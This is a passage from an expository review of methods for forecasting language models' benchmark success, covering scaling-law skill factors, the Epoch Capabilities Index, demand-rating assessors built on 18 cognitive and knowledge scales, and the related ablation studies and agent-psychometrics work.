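$$\text{skill} = \text{family's starting level} + \beta_1 \ln(\text{size}) + \beta_2 \ln(\text{data}) + \beta_3 \ln(\text{size})\ln(\text{data})$$

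Cai and colleagues used data on 285 language models from 170 families, tested on 12 benchmarks. They settled on four skills using a standard criterion that weighs fit against complexity. To make the skills interpretable, they tied each one to an "anchor" benchmark that depends on that skill alone. They chose MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BIG-Bench Hard for logical and linguistic reasoning.

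The estimated coefficients for training data and model size differ considerably between skills. Mathematics depends more on data (0.77) than on size (0.43), while common sense depends more on size (0.84) than on data (0.38). Instruction following depends less on both (0.32 for data and 0.19 for size), which is plausible because developers usually teach it in a later stage of training.

Cai and colleagues then held back the larger members of several model families, such as Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, while keeping smaller members in the training data. They calculated a 95% prediction interval for each score, and nearly all the intervals contained the true value. Most were fairly narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, were wide. Intervals improve on single forecasts because users can see when a prediction is too imprecise to act on.

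However, the intervals don't show that four skills predict better than one, because a one-skill model could also produce intervals that contain 95% of the scores, though they might be wider. The skill-specific pattern was found in the fitted data, and the held-back scores are consistent with it.

I would also be cautious about relying on the curves in extreme cases. With a budget of 4 × 10²¹ operations, the fitted model predicts that the best system for mathematics has only 70 million parameters and is trained on 9.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). I doubt anyone would build that system to do well at mathematics. The predicted best system for common sense is 64 times larger and is trained on a sixty-fourth of the data. Both predictions are at limits that Cai and colleagues set to stay within the range of their data.

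### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known current scale with one number per system is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. It applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the capability of system *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α is the benchmark's slope. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so the index fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

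The main advantage of using a few general factors is that they can be estimated from a table of scores with many gaps. Ho and colleagues fitted their model to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores. Two systems that share no benchmark can still be compared through other systems that share benchmarks with both. Researchers can therefore track progress over years, even though each benchmark stops being useful once the best systems approach a perfect score.

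For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the curve reproduces the scores with an average R squared of 0.81. This again measures fit, because the same scores went into the estimates. The errors vary by developer. Claude models score higher than the curve implies on a programming benchmark and lower on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models score higher on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that developers specialise, which a single number can't represent.

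In one check, Ho and colleagues did test predictions on held-back systems. They predicted the *time horizon* measured by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the systems and tested it on the rest. The R squared was 0.85, compared with 0.75 when the predictor was the system's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The median across the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten systems.

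The result shows that the combined number also predicts a measure from outside the table. But this is only one target, and the systems range from weak to very strong, which makes a high R squared easier to reach. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the index can include many benchmarks because it isn't tied to any outside quantity, but that its units are harder to interpret than the other measure's.

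### What a new benchmark needs before anyone can forecast it

A forecast based on a few general factors needs some other systems' scores on the new benchmark first. With three components, the forecast requires estimating three loadings and an average, so at least four systems must be scored on the benchmark, and in practice more. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave forecasts nearly as good as all 47 in their training data. The chosen models need to differ in their strengths as well as in overall level. Forecasts from randomly chosen models were much worse, even with 20 models.

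Those first results must also be informative, which they may not be if the benchmark is very hard. Suppose the best available systems have about the same capability and all score 1.8%. The benchmark could have a slope of 1 and a difficulty four units above them, or a slope of 2 and a difficulty two units above them. A future system two units stronger would score 12% in the first case and 50% in the second. Ho and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are uncertain for this reason, and probably too high.

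The requirement is stricter for predicting single items, because item response theory needs earlier answers to each item. A new insurance claim has no earlier answers, so unless the analyst predicts its difficulty from its content, the best available forecast is the system's average on similar claims.

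## How well do task demands predict success on unseen tasks?

Demand-based prediction relies on judgements of what a task requires, which someone can make by reading the task, such as a new insurance claim, before anyone has attempted it. An analyst rates the demands of items a system has already tried, fits a predictor of success to those ratings, and then rates the new items to predict success on them.

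### A forerunner in a simulated arena

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) infers the capabilities of agents that search a simulated 3D arena for a reward from their task performance. An agent that fails to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall may have forgotten where it was, navigated badly, or not understood that hidden things still exist. If the same agent does well on hard memory and navigation tasks, the third explanation becomes the most likely.

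To make such reasoning systematic, they took the results of 68 competition entrants on 69 simple tasks. They described each task by the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was to the left or right and in front of or behind the agent. They then wrote equations for how these features should affect success. One compares the agent's navigation ability with the reward's distance and position, and another compares its visual ability with how small the reward is. Each comparison gives a number between 0 and 1. They multiplied the two numbers, because good navigation is no use to an agent that can't see the reward, and adjusted the product for noise to get the chance of success. An agent with 0.9 for navigation and 0.5 for vision would have a chance of 0.45 before the adjustment.

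Bayesian inference uses these equations to estimate which abilities would make an agent's observed successes and failures likely. The same equations then predict the agent's results on new tasks from those abilities. The best and worst entrants, which solved 99% and 4% of the tasks, were strong and weak in both abilities respectively, but some in the middle were clearly stronger in one than the other.

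The method needs only one agent's results, but someone has to write new equations for every kind of task. Zhou and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, point out that this makes the method hard to scale. They used general scales instead of the measured features of one arena, and a language model instead of expert annotators.

### Eighteen scales and a guessing rate

| Group | What the scales rate |
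|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied, formal, natural and social sciences; everyday knowledge |
| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality; volume |

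The extraneous scales cover things that make an item harder without requiring more of any capability. An exercise with ten easy additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, is harder than a single addition because it has a higher volume, but it doesn't require more quantitative reasoning. Unguessability, the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong, is the nineteenth input.

Zhou and colleagues use a rule of thumb to make levels comparable across scales. They aim to put an item at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people would have at least a 95% chance of including someone who solves it, but a group of 100 would not. This means that between 0.3% and 3% of people can solve the item. Both percentages fall by a factor of ten with each higher level. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate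 education.

The rule guided the people who wrote the rubrics. GPT-4o then rates the items, using one rubric and one item at a time. Each rubric describes every level and gives three example items for it. GPT-4o outputs a whole number from 0 to 5.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the authors rated 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and otherwise took a majority vote. They measured agreement with r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ratings. It is 1 for perfect agreement, and researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good. Agreement among the people's first ratings averaged 0.83. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, and ranged from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94 for verbal expression and natural science.

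These figures are good but leave room for error. On a six-level scale, two raters who always differ by one level still score 0.83 under the standard formula. A high score on the index is also easier to reach when most items are rated 0. In the sample for modelling other minds, GPT-4o and the human raters agreed on 0 for more than half of the items.

Some of GPT-4o's errors are large. The human raters gave a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation a 0 for applied science, while GPT-4o gave it a 4, perhaps because it counted biology as medicine. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues report finding cases where GPT-4o rated an item's main demand at least two levels above the human consensus, but none where it was that far below.

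### Reading an ability from a curve

Zhou and colleagues estimate a system's ability in logic from its success rate at each level of logic demand. Items with high logic ratings are often demanding in other ways too, which would mix several causes of failure, so they keep an item at logic level 3 only if none of its other demands exceeds 3. They do the same at every level and for every scale, then fit a falling logistic curve to the success rates.

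For LLaMA-3.1-405B and natural science, 3,785 of the 16,108 items remain. The model solves 62% of them, and its curve crosses 50% at an ability of 4.3. The main advantage of an ability over an average score is that it doesn't depend on how many items there are at each level. Copying the level-5 items 500 times would push the model's average success rate below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability, would stay the same.

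The selected items still aren't pure tests of one capability. An item at logic level 4 can also require level-4 knowledge, so a system that lacks the knowledge will get too low an estimate for logic. Some scales also have little data, such as modelling other minds, which has only about 300 items.

The final ability is the area under the curve, which is never negative and is usually close to the level where the curve crosses 50%. For a curve with a slope of 1, the area is 4.31 if the crossing is at level 4.3 and 1.31 if it is at level 1, so the two measures differ noticeably for weak systems.

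The estimates are less certain for the strongest systems. On some scales, these systems still solve more than half of the level-5 items, so the level at which they would succeed half the time lies beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary point with no successes at level 20 to make the curve fall, and give it as much weight as all the real points together. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend partly on that assumption.

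The profiles differ between systems in plausible ways. Very large models have higher knowledge abilities than small and distilled ones. Models trained to reason at length before answering have higher abilities in logic and mathematics, as expected, but also in identifying relevant information and modelling other minds.

### The main held-out results

For each system, the assessor is a random forest that estimates the chance of success on an item from its 18 demand ratings and its unguessability. One tree might check whether the logic rating is above 3, then whether the unguessability is above 80, and give the system's success rate on training items with the same results on both checks. The forest averages many such trees. Because the assessor doesn't use the systems' abilities, its results are evidence about the ratings and only indirectly about the ability profiles.

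Zhou and colleagues tested it on 15 systems: six from OpenAI, five LLaMA models from Meta, and four Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The table gives AUROC first and ECE second. The averages weight each system by its success rate, so o1, which solved 84.3% of the items, counts about eight times as much as Babbage-002.

| Test | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
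| Random items (in-distribution) | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| Held-out tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| Held-out benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On random items, the demand ratings distinguish successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model does, with a higher AUROC for only four of the 15 systems. They do better on unfamiliar data. Their AUROC is 0.022 higher on held-out tasks, where they lead for 13 systems, and 0.055 higher on held-out benchmarks, where they lead for all 15. Weighting the systems equally barely changes the lead on held-out benchmarks (0.059).

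All 15 systems answered the same items, though, so their results are not independent confirmations. If the ratings happen to suit a few of the 20 benchmarks, that will affect the results for every system. The preprint's tables give no intervals for the averages, so it is hard to tell how much the lead of 0.055 might change with other benchmarks.

Predictions from the demand ratings are the best calibrated in all three tests, with about a third or a quarter of the fine-tuned model's calibration error. Their ECE of 0.037 on held-out benchmarks is low enough for the insurer to estimate roughly how many of a large batch of claims a system would get right, if the claims resemble the benchmarks. The preprint doesn't report a Brier score, which would have shown how much better the probabilities are than always predicting the system's average.

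The *Nature* version confirms the main figures. In its supplement, Zhou and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.838 on random items and pairs of 0.811 / 0.024 and 0.747 / 0.038 for the two held-out tests. The captions assign the better pair to held-out benchmarks and the worse pair to held-out tasks. They are almost certainly swapped, because the supplement's other tables have the same order as the preprint.

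The pooled AUROCs do not show how well the assessor ranks items within a new benchmark. Part of the 0.747 may come from distinguishing harder new benchmarks from easier ones. That is still an achievement, since the assessor has no averages for the held-out benchmarks.

### Why are reasoning models harder to predict on new benchmarks?

The results also differ greatly between systems, which the averages don't show. The first three columns of figures below are AUROCs for the demand-based assessor, and the last is for the fine-tuned LLaMA.

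| System | Random items | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks | Fine-tuned LLaMA, held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.826 | 0.740 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.818 | 0.712 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 0.820 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.721 |
| o1-mini | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.728 | 0.684 |
| o1 | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.710 | 0.704 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 0.828 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.673 |
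| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.676 | 0.649 |

The last four are reasoning models. The drop from random items to held-out benchmarks is 0.143 for o1 and 0.056 for GPT-4o. Across all 15 systems, it averages 0.127 for the six reasoning models and 0.054 for the other nine. On held-out benchmarks, the average lead over fine-tuning is smaller for reasoning models, at 0.024 compared with 0.082 for the others, and it is only 0.006 for o1.

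Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the general decline on unfamiliar data: the battery covers the possible combinations of demands too thinly, and it has too few very hard items to challenge the best systems. They add that it also has too few very easy items for the weakest systems. The shortage of easy items is partly a result of leaving out benchmarks on which the best models already scored 75% or more.

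The size of the drop in AUROC depends more on whether a model is a reasoning model than on how strong it is, so the shortage of hard items doesn't explain why it drops more for reasoning models. GPT-4o and R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B solve almost the same share of the battery, 71.3% and 69.8%, but AUROC drops by 0.137 for R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, the reasoning model, more than twice as much as for GPT-4o. Weaker models show the same pattern. R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B fails 44.5% of the items, so it has plenty of hard ones, yet its AUROC also drops by 0.137. The AUROC of LLaMA-3.2-11B, which fails somewhat more often, drops by only 0.034.

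A shortage of hard items should also lower the AUROC on random items, but o1 still reaches 0.853 there. Adding very hard items would probably raise all the AUROCs, but some of that gain would be easy to get, because almost any predictor can correctly predict that a system will fail an extremely hard item.

The evidence for thin coverage is stronger. Eighteen scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion combinations, but the battery has only 16,108 items, many with nearly identical ratings. Zhou and colleagues made a lighter version by removing 62% of the items, chosen at random from those whose ratings closely matched others, and the ability profiles barely changed.

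The assessor trained on all 15 systems at once had 15 times as much data, but its AUROC on held-out benchmarks was 0.735, slightly below that of the separate assessors. This also suggests that coverage is the limit, since adding systems gives more results on the same items but no new combinations of demands.

But every system answered the same items, so thin coverage can explain why the drop is larger for reasoning models only if it affects them more. Their failures may be concentrated in a few unusual benchmarks. The battery's chemistry benchmark, for example, requires specialised knowledge and hardly overlaps with the others. If a model reasons well but lacks that knowledge, keeping the chemistry items out of the training data removes many of the examples from which the assessor could have learned where the model fails.

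Zhou and colleagues also tried a simpler assessor, logistic regression, which predicts success from a weighted sum of the demands. On held-out benchmarks, it did almost as well as the random forest for LLaMA-3.2-11B (0.782 against 0.786) and equally well for GPT-3.5 Turbo (both 0.776). For these models, success falls as demands rise in much the same way on new benchmarks as on old ones. For o1, logistic regression's score fell from 0.796 on random items to 0.607 on held-out benchmarks, so the weights it learned on familiar benchmarks transferred poorly.

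The drop for reasoning models also comes mostly from holding out whole benchmarks. Holding out tasks lowers the AUROC for o1 by only 0.042, because other tasks from the same benchmark usually remain in the training data. Holding out the whole benchmark lowers it by another 0.101. This suggests that the assessor for o1 relies heavily on what it has learned about each benchmark, and less on a general relation between demands and success. AUROCs calculated within each benchmark would show whether it does. If so, the AUROC for o1 on random items was inflated, and wider coverage wouldn't fully raise held-out predictions to that level.

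Zhou and colleagues also cite the low calibration errors as a sign that the ratings are sound and that the data are the problem. That argument is weak, because a predictor that gave every item roughly o1's average success rate would also be well calibrated. On held-out benchmarks, o1 has an ECE of 0.015, the second lowest of all 15 systems, although its AUROC is among the lower ones.

Grading errors may also limit prediction. In a manual check of 100 grades, 98 were correct. If 2% of o1's correct answers are graded as wrong, they make up about a tenth of its recorded failures, because o1 fails so rarely. No assessor could predict those failures from the demands. Such errors lower the highest AUROC an assessor can reach for strong systems, but they affect random items too, so they don't explain the drop on held-out benchmarks.

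### Predicting with a formula instead of an assessor

The ability profile can make predictions by itself. The formula that Zhou and colleagues use extends the calculation from the syllogism example to all the scales:

$$S=\left(\frac{1}{19}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r+\left(1-\frac{u}{100}\right)^r\right]\right)^{1/r}$$

Here *a* is the system's ability on a scale, *d* is the item's demand, σ is the logistic function and *u* is the unguessability. *S*, the predicted chance of success, is a generalised mean, and *r* controls how strongly low values affect it. When *r* = 1, it is the ordinary average. As *r* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and when *r* is very negative, it is close to the lowest value.

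In the syllogism example, System A's four gaps between ability and demand gave probabilities of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Without the guessing term, combining them with *r* = 0.25 gives 0.57, which is between their geometric mean of 0.52 and their ordinary average of 0.67.

| *r* | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.738 | 0.206 |
| 0.25 | 0.757 | 0.106 |
| 1 (ordinary average) | 0.741 | 0.137 |

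An AUROC of 0.757 is good for a formula that was not trained on how demands combine. For GPT-4o it reaches 0.826. The trained assessor has the same AUROC on held-out benchmarks, but the two figures are not comparable because the formula's abilities were estimated from the same battery it is tested on. The choice of *r* = 0.25 was also based on those results. With only 18 abilities per system and thousands of items, overfitting to single items is probably small. The larger problem is that each benchmark's results helped to set the abilities used to predict them. A fair test would leave out each benchmark in turn, re-estimate the abilities from the rest, and then predict the items left out.

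The calibration is much worse than the trained assessor's, and the guessing term is one likely reason. For an open question with an unguessability of 100, that term is 0, so the geometric mean is also 0, however able the system is. With *r* = 0.25, the prediction can't exceed 0.81. This would affect strong systems most, which is consistent with the calibration errors at *r* = 0 of 0.312 for o1 and 0.068 for Babbage-002.

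The formula also fits poorly with the explanation that a system fails because one ability is too low. If a system's ability is three levels above the demand on all 18 scales for a four-option question, the formula with *r* = 0.25 predicts a 0.90 chance of success. If the logic demand then rises to three levels above the system's ability, the logistic function gives a chance of only 5% for logic alone. But the prediction drops only to 0.80, because the other 17 scales, where ability still exceeds demand, outweigh logic. Such a formula can still rank items fairly well, and AUROC depends only on their order, but its estimate of whether this system will solve this question would be badly misleading.

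The subtraction also assumes that a one-level gap means the same on every scale. The random forest doesn't need this assumption, because its trees use only the order of the levels.

### Do the results depend on GPT-4o's ratings?

If the demand levels describe the items, other competent annotators should produce similar ratings and similar predictions. The supplement tests this with DeepSeek-V3, whose ratings have an average agreement of 0.83 with the human consensus. The assessor's AUROC with these ratings is 0.835 on random items, 0.809 on held-out tasks and 0.739 on held-out benchmarks, all within 0.01 of the results with GPT-4o's ratings. Ratings from the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct agree less with the human consensus (0.74) and give worse predictions.

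Changing the annotator affects the averages less than the results for single systems. On held-out benchmarks, the AUROC for o1 falls from 0.710 with GPT-4o's ratings to 0.673 with DeepSeek-V3's, below the fine-tuned LLaMA's 0.704. So the claim that demand ratings predict best for every system on new benchmarks depends on the annotator, at least for o1.

Changing the annotator also helps check whether GPT-4o is easy to predict because it rated the items itself. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, GPT-4o is still the most predictable system on random items (0.876), but LLaMA-3.1-405B is slightly more predictable on held-out benchmarks (0.810 versus 0.802). Rating the items itself may have made GPT-4o slightly easier to predict on those benchmarks, but that can't explain most of its predictability.

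Zhou and colleagues looked for such an advantage more directly. They compared GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters to its failures on the same questions. The correlations for the 18 scales average −0.06, and they conclude that there is little or no association. But the individual correlations range from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied science. With about 50 items per scale, about one scale in 20 should have a correlation beyond ±0.28 by chance, but five of the 18 do. The samples are too small to explain this pattern, but the results don't rule out a link on some scales.

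They also shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, which should not change what a question requires, and had GPT-4o rate the questions again. Agreement with the original ratings averaged 0.92, but was only 0.74 for everyday knowledge. Even with agreement of 0.92, almost half of the ratings could have moved by one level, if none moved further. The forest can average out much of this noise over thousands of items, but a single claim has only one set of ratings. The insurer could rate each claim several times and use the average.

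Shuffling is also a mild test. Rewording the questions would better show whether the ratings depend on what an item requires or on how it is written. Zhou and colleagues note a related limit of the method, which is that a system can answer two phrasings of a question differently even though both would normally get the same demand levels.

### Extensions to workplaces and agents

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems' propensities, builds on the scales by describing each prompt with the same 18 ratings.

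*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to jobs. Three of its five authors also worked on the original study, so it is not an independent check. The researchers wrote 18 new rubrics for basic capacities in four areas: memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills. They reasoned that an employer can take these capacities for granted in an adult applicant but not in an AI system. They then rated the items of existing benchmarks and used the results to profile six AI systems.

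For the workplace side of the comparison, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capacity was for their work. They did not rate real tasks because that would require a collection of examples from each job, and most jobs have no such collection. A system gets a high suitability score if it is strong in the capacities that matter most for the work.

A job can depend on an ability without requiring a high level of it. Memory may be essential to a receptionist's job even if no single task requires much of it, so a modest memory could be enough. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't test whether a system meets the level a task requires, and they recommend using them only to choose where to run a trial. An insurer with a file of past claims can do better, because it can rate the difficulty of the claims themselves.

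Success is harder to predict for agents, because much of what a task requires may not be in the written request. A request to fix a bug can be one sentence long, while the difficulty of the fix depends on thousands of lines of code. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts the success of coding agents with a model from item response theory, estimating the difficulty of new tasks from their features. Information about the state of the code, the tests and the reference solution all improved on predictions made from the problem statement alone. The paper also treats an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for the *scaffold*, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files.

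This approach uses ability and difficulty rather than a profile of demands, so it doesn't test the 18 scales. But it does suggest that someone rating an agent's task should read the code as well as the request. The reference solution is less useful in practice, since nobody has one for an unfixed bug.

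## Does held-out prediction favour many dimensions over few?

The demand-based assessor's results on new benchmarks don't show whether it needs all 19 inputs, so Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of random forest on smaller sets of inputs and repeated the three tests. They also replaced the demand ratings with a single difficulty rating. The first three columns of figures are average AUROCs, and the last is the calibration error on held-out benchmarks.

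| Inputs | Random items | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks | ECE, held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 | 0.037 |
| 11 broad dimensions | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 | 0.042 |
| Six selected inputs | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.056 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 | 0.042 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 | 0.089 |
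| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 | 0.090 |

Each of the 11 broad dimensions is the highest rating in a group of related scales. The six selected inputs are unguessability and the ratings for knowing what one knows, formal sciences, learning and abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information.

Going from six inputs to 19 raises the AUROC by 0.028 on random items and 0.026 on held-out tasks, but by only 0.005 on held-out benchmarks. The larger set is still better calibrated on those benchmarks, with an average calibration error of 3.7 percentage points compared with 5.6 for the six.

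Zhou and colleagues chose the six inputs by shuffling each input's values among the items and measuring how much worse the predictions became. The held-out benchmarks influenced this choice, so the 0.742 may be slightly too high and the true gap may be wider.

Zhou and colleagues also added inputs one at a time, starting with the most important. The AUROC levelled off after about eight, especially on unseen tasks and benchmarks. They suggest that the forest may be overfitting, in which case more training data or a stronger method would let it use more inputs. They also suggest that the best inputs may differ between benchmarks.

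I suggest a third explanation, that the extra ratings may help the forest identify items from benchmarks in its training data. If this is the main reason, increasing the inputs from six to 19 should improve prediction only slightly within each benchmark, even when the held-out items are chosen at random.

The most useful inputs also differ between model families. Logical reasoning ranks second for the LLaMA models and fifth for OpenAI's, but isn't in the top ten for the Qwen models distilled from R1. Knowledge of natural sciences ranks fourth for the distilled models but is outside the top ten for the other two families. This may be because a demand stops being informative once a model can nearly always meet it. A short list of inputs chosen for one generation of models could therefore predict the next one's performance poorly. That is a reason to keep more scales than the current averages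 seem to justify.

### How close does one difficulty rating come?

GPT-4o's five-point difficulty rating is the closest thing in these experiments to a one-dimensional description of the items. Its AUROC is 0.110 below the full set's on random items but 0.048 below on new benchmarks, because from the first test to the second the rating's AUROC falls by only 0.030 and the full set's by 0.092.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the single rating, because its forest has no input that indicates whether a question is multiple-choice. Adding unguessability as a second input would be an easy improvement.

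The single rating clearly falls short in calibration on new benchmarks. Its ECE is 0.001 on random items, since the forest only has to learn a success rate for each of the five levels, but rises to 0.090 on new benchmarks. So a question rated 4 on one benchmark can have quite different odds of success from a question rated 4 on another.

The averages hide a large difference between reasoning models and other models. These are the AUROCs on held-out benchmarks for the seven systems compared earlier:

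| System | All 19 | 11 broad | Six selected | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.733 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 0.818 | 0.810 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 0.786 | 0.773 | 0.768 | 0.712 |
| o1-mini | 0.728 | 0.745 | 0.734 | 0.713 |
| o1 | 0.710 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.672 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 0.691 | 0.701 | 0.691 | 0.703 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 0.676 | 0.682 | 0.666 | 0.667 |

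For the first three systems, the full set beats the single rating by an average of 0.085. For the four reasoning models, its average lead is only 0.013, and the single rating is better for one of them. The 11 broad dimensions also beat the full set for all four. So the evidence for many dimensions on new benchmarks comes mainly from the older kind of model.

More structure doesn't always help, either. Adding a written rubric to the difficulty rating lowered its AUROC on new benchmarks from 0.699 to 0.660. Bloom's taxonomy of learning goals reached 0.582 there, and Miller and Tang's six uses of language models reached 0.558. Combining each with the plain difficulty rating raised these to 0.706 and 0.711, barely above the rating alone. Miller and Tang's scheme has as many categories as there are selected inputs, but its AUROC is 0.184 lower, so the choice of dimensions matters more than their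 number.

### Describing items and describing systems

These ablations show how many dimensions are useful for describing *items*, while low-dimensional studies estimate how many are needed to describe differences between *systems*. The two numbers can be very different, and people often confuse them.

The linear logistic test model gives each system one ability and uses the same demand weights for all systems. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for logic, 0.3 for verbal comprehension and 0.2 for volume. An insurance claim with demands of 4, 2 and 1, in that order, has a difficulty of 2.8, and one with demands of 1, 4 and 3 has a difficulty of 2.3. A system with an ability of 3 has a 55% chance of getting the first claim right and a 67% chance on the second. For a system with an ability of 2, the chances are 31% and 43%.

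Three numbers describe each claim here, but one is enough to describe each system, so the stronger system has the better chance on every claim. Reversals like the one between Systems A and B can occur only if the weights differ between systems, for example because logic is a bigger obstacle for A than for B.

18 ratings can predict better than one even if one factor explains most of the differences between systems. The ablations can't settle whether one factor does explain most of them, because Zhou and colleagues calculate AUROC separately for each system, and a system's overall strength has no effect on the order of its own items.

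*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) reports a parallel experiment on human exams, in which Razavi and Powers tried to predict how difficult questions are for people. A model that combined many rated features came closer to the measured difficulty than GPT-4o's direct rating did. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) gives the number of features as 20 for mathematics and 13 for reading. The model predicted a single number per question, so many ratings can be useful even when the aim is not to describe different kinds of test-taker.

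The linear logistic test model also needs far fewer parameters than a Rasch model, which has to estimate a difficulty from past answers for each of the battery's 16,108 items. The linear logistic model replaces these difficulties with 18 weights, which also give a difficulty for any new item that someone has rated. Its limitation is that two items with identical ratings must have the same difficulty.

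### Can one ability be enough if difficulty comes from the content?

*Agent psychometrics* uses nearly the same model for coding agents. Language models rate 15 features of each task, such as how complex the fix is and how easy it is to check. A linear regression predicts each task's difficulty from these ratings, and each agent has one overall ability.

On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, this reached an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.718 for predicting each agent's average success rate. The paper also held out two whole benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, which has harder software tasks, and GSO, which is about making code faster.

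| Source of the difficulty estimate | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| None (the language model's average success rate) | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Text embeddings | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Rated features | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Agents' actual results on the tasks | 0.913 | 0.912 |

The last row is an upper limit for this kind of model, because its task difficulties are estimated partly from the results it predicts. But fitting to the test data can't fully explain its score. In another test, on SWE-bench Verified, the paper held out random single results and kept other agents' results on the same tasks, and a model with one overall ability per agent reached an AUROC of 0.939.

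For these benchmarks, most of the error comes from judging how difficult a new task is, and very little from describing each agent with one number. All four of the paper's benchmarks are about software, though, and one ability could be enough for coding but not for a mixture of law exams, chemistry and arithmetic. Pooling many agents also inflates these AUROCs.

In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) more directly compared a model that gives each AI system several latent abilities with a model that gives it only one. They used 11 groups of test questions, which they call scenarios, and predicted each question's traits from its text. Both models used the same five-fold split.

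The multi-ability model consistently ranked systems on a new question from the same scenario better than the one-ability model did. The one-ability model puts the systems in the same order on every question, so this gain shows that the order changes from question to question in a partly predictable way. The multi-ability model was competitive at ranking questions for a given system in most scenarios, but its advantage there was less consistent.

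Neither result carried over well to new kinds of question. When Shang and colleagues trained on one scenario and tested on another, the AUROCs for ranking one system's questions were much closer to 0.5. Those figures are the 90th percentile across systems, so about nine in ten systems scored lower.

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimated 35 named mathematical abilities for each of 41 models. Their predictions had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89 within benchmarks and 0.77 to 0.86 across them. These figures are well above trivial baselines, but they don't show that 35 abilities predict better than one. All three benchmarks are about mathematics, so moving between them is a smaller step than moving from mathematics to law.

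### The nearest thing to a direct contest

No study found so far tests a few latent factors against rated demand levels on the same items, systems and hold-outs. The closest is *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which compares named skills with unnamed latent dimensions. Its data cover 3,811 language models and 9,523 items from five benchmarks.

GPT-4o-mini listed the skills that each item requires, and the 13,276 resulting phrases were grouped into 100 skills. Each item is marked only as requiring a skill or not, whereas the demand ratings have levels. A neural network estimates each model's mastery of each skill and predicts an item's difficulty from its text. The rival model, IRTNet, also takes the item's text as input but can use all of its unnamed dimensions for every item.

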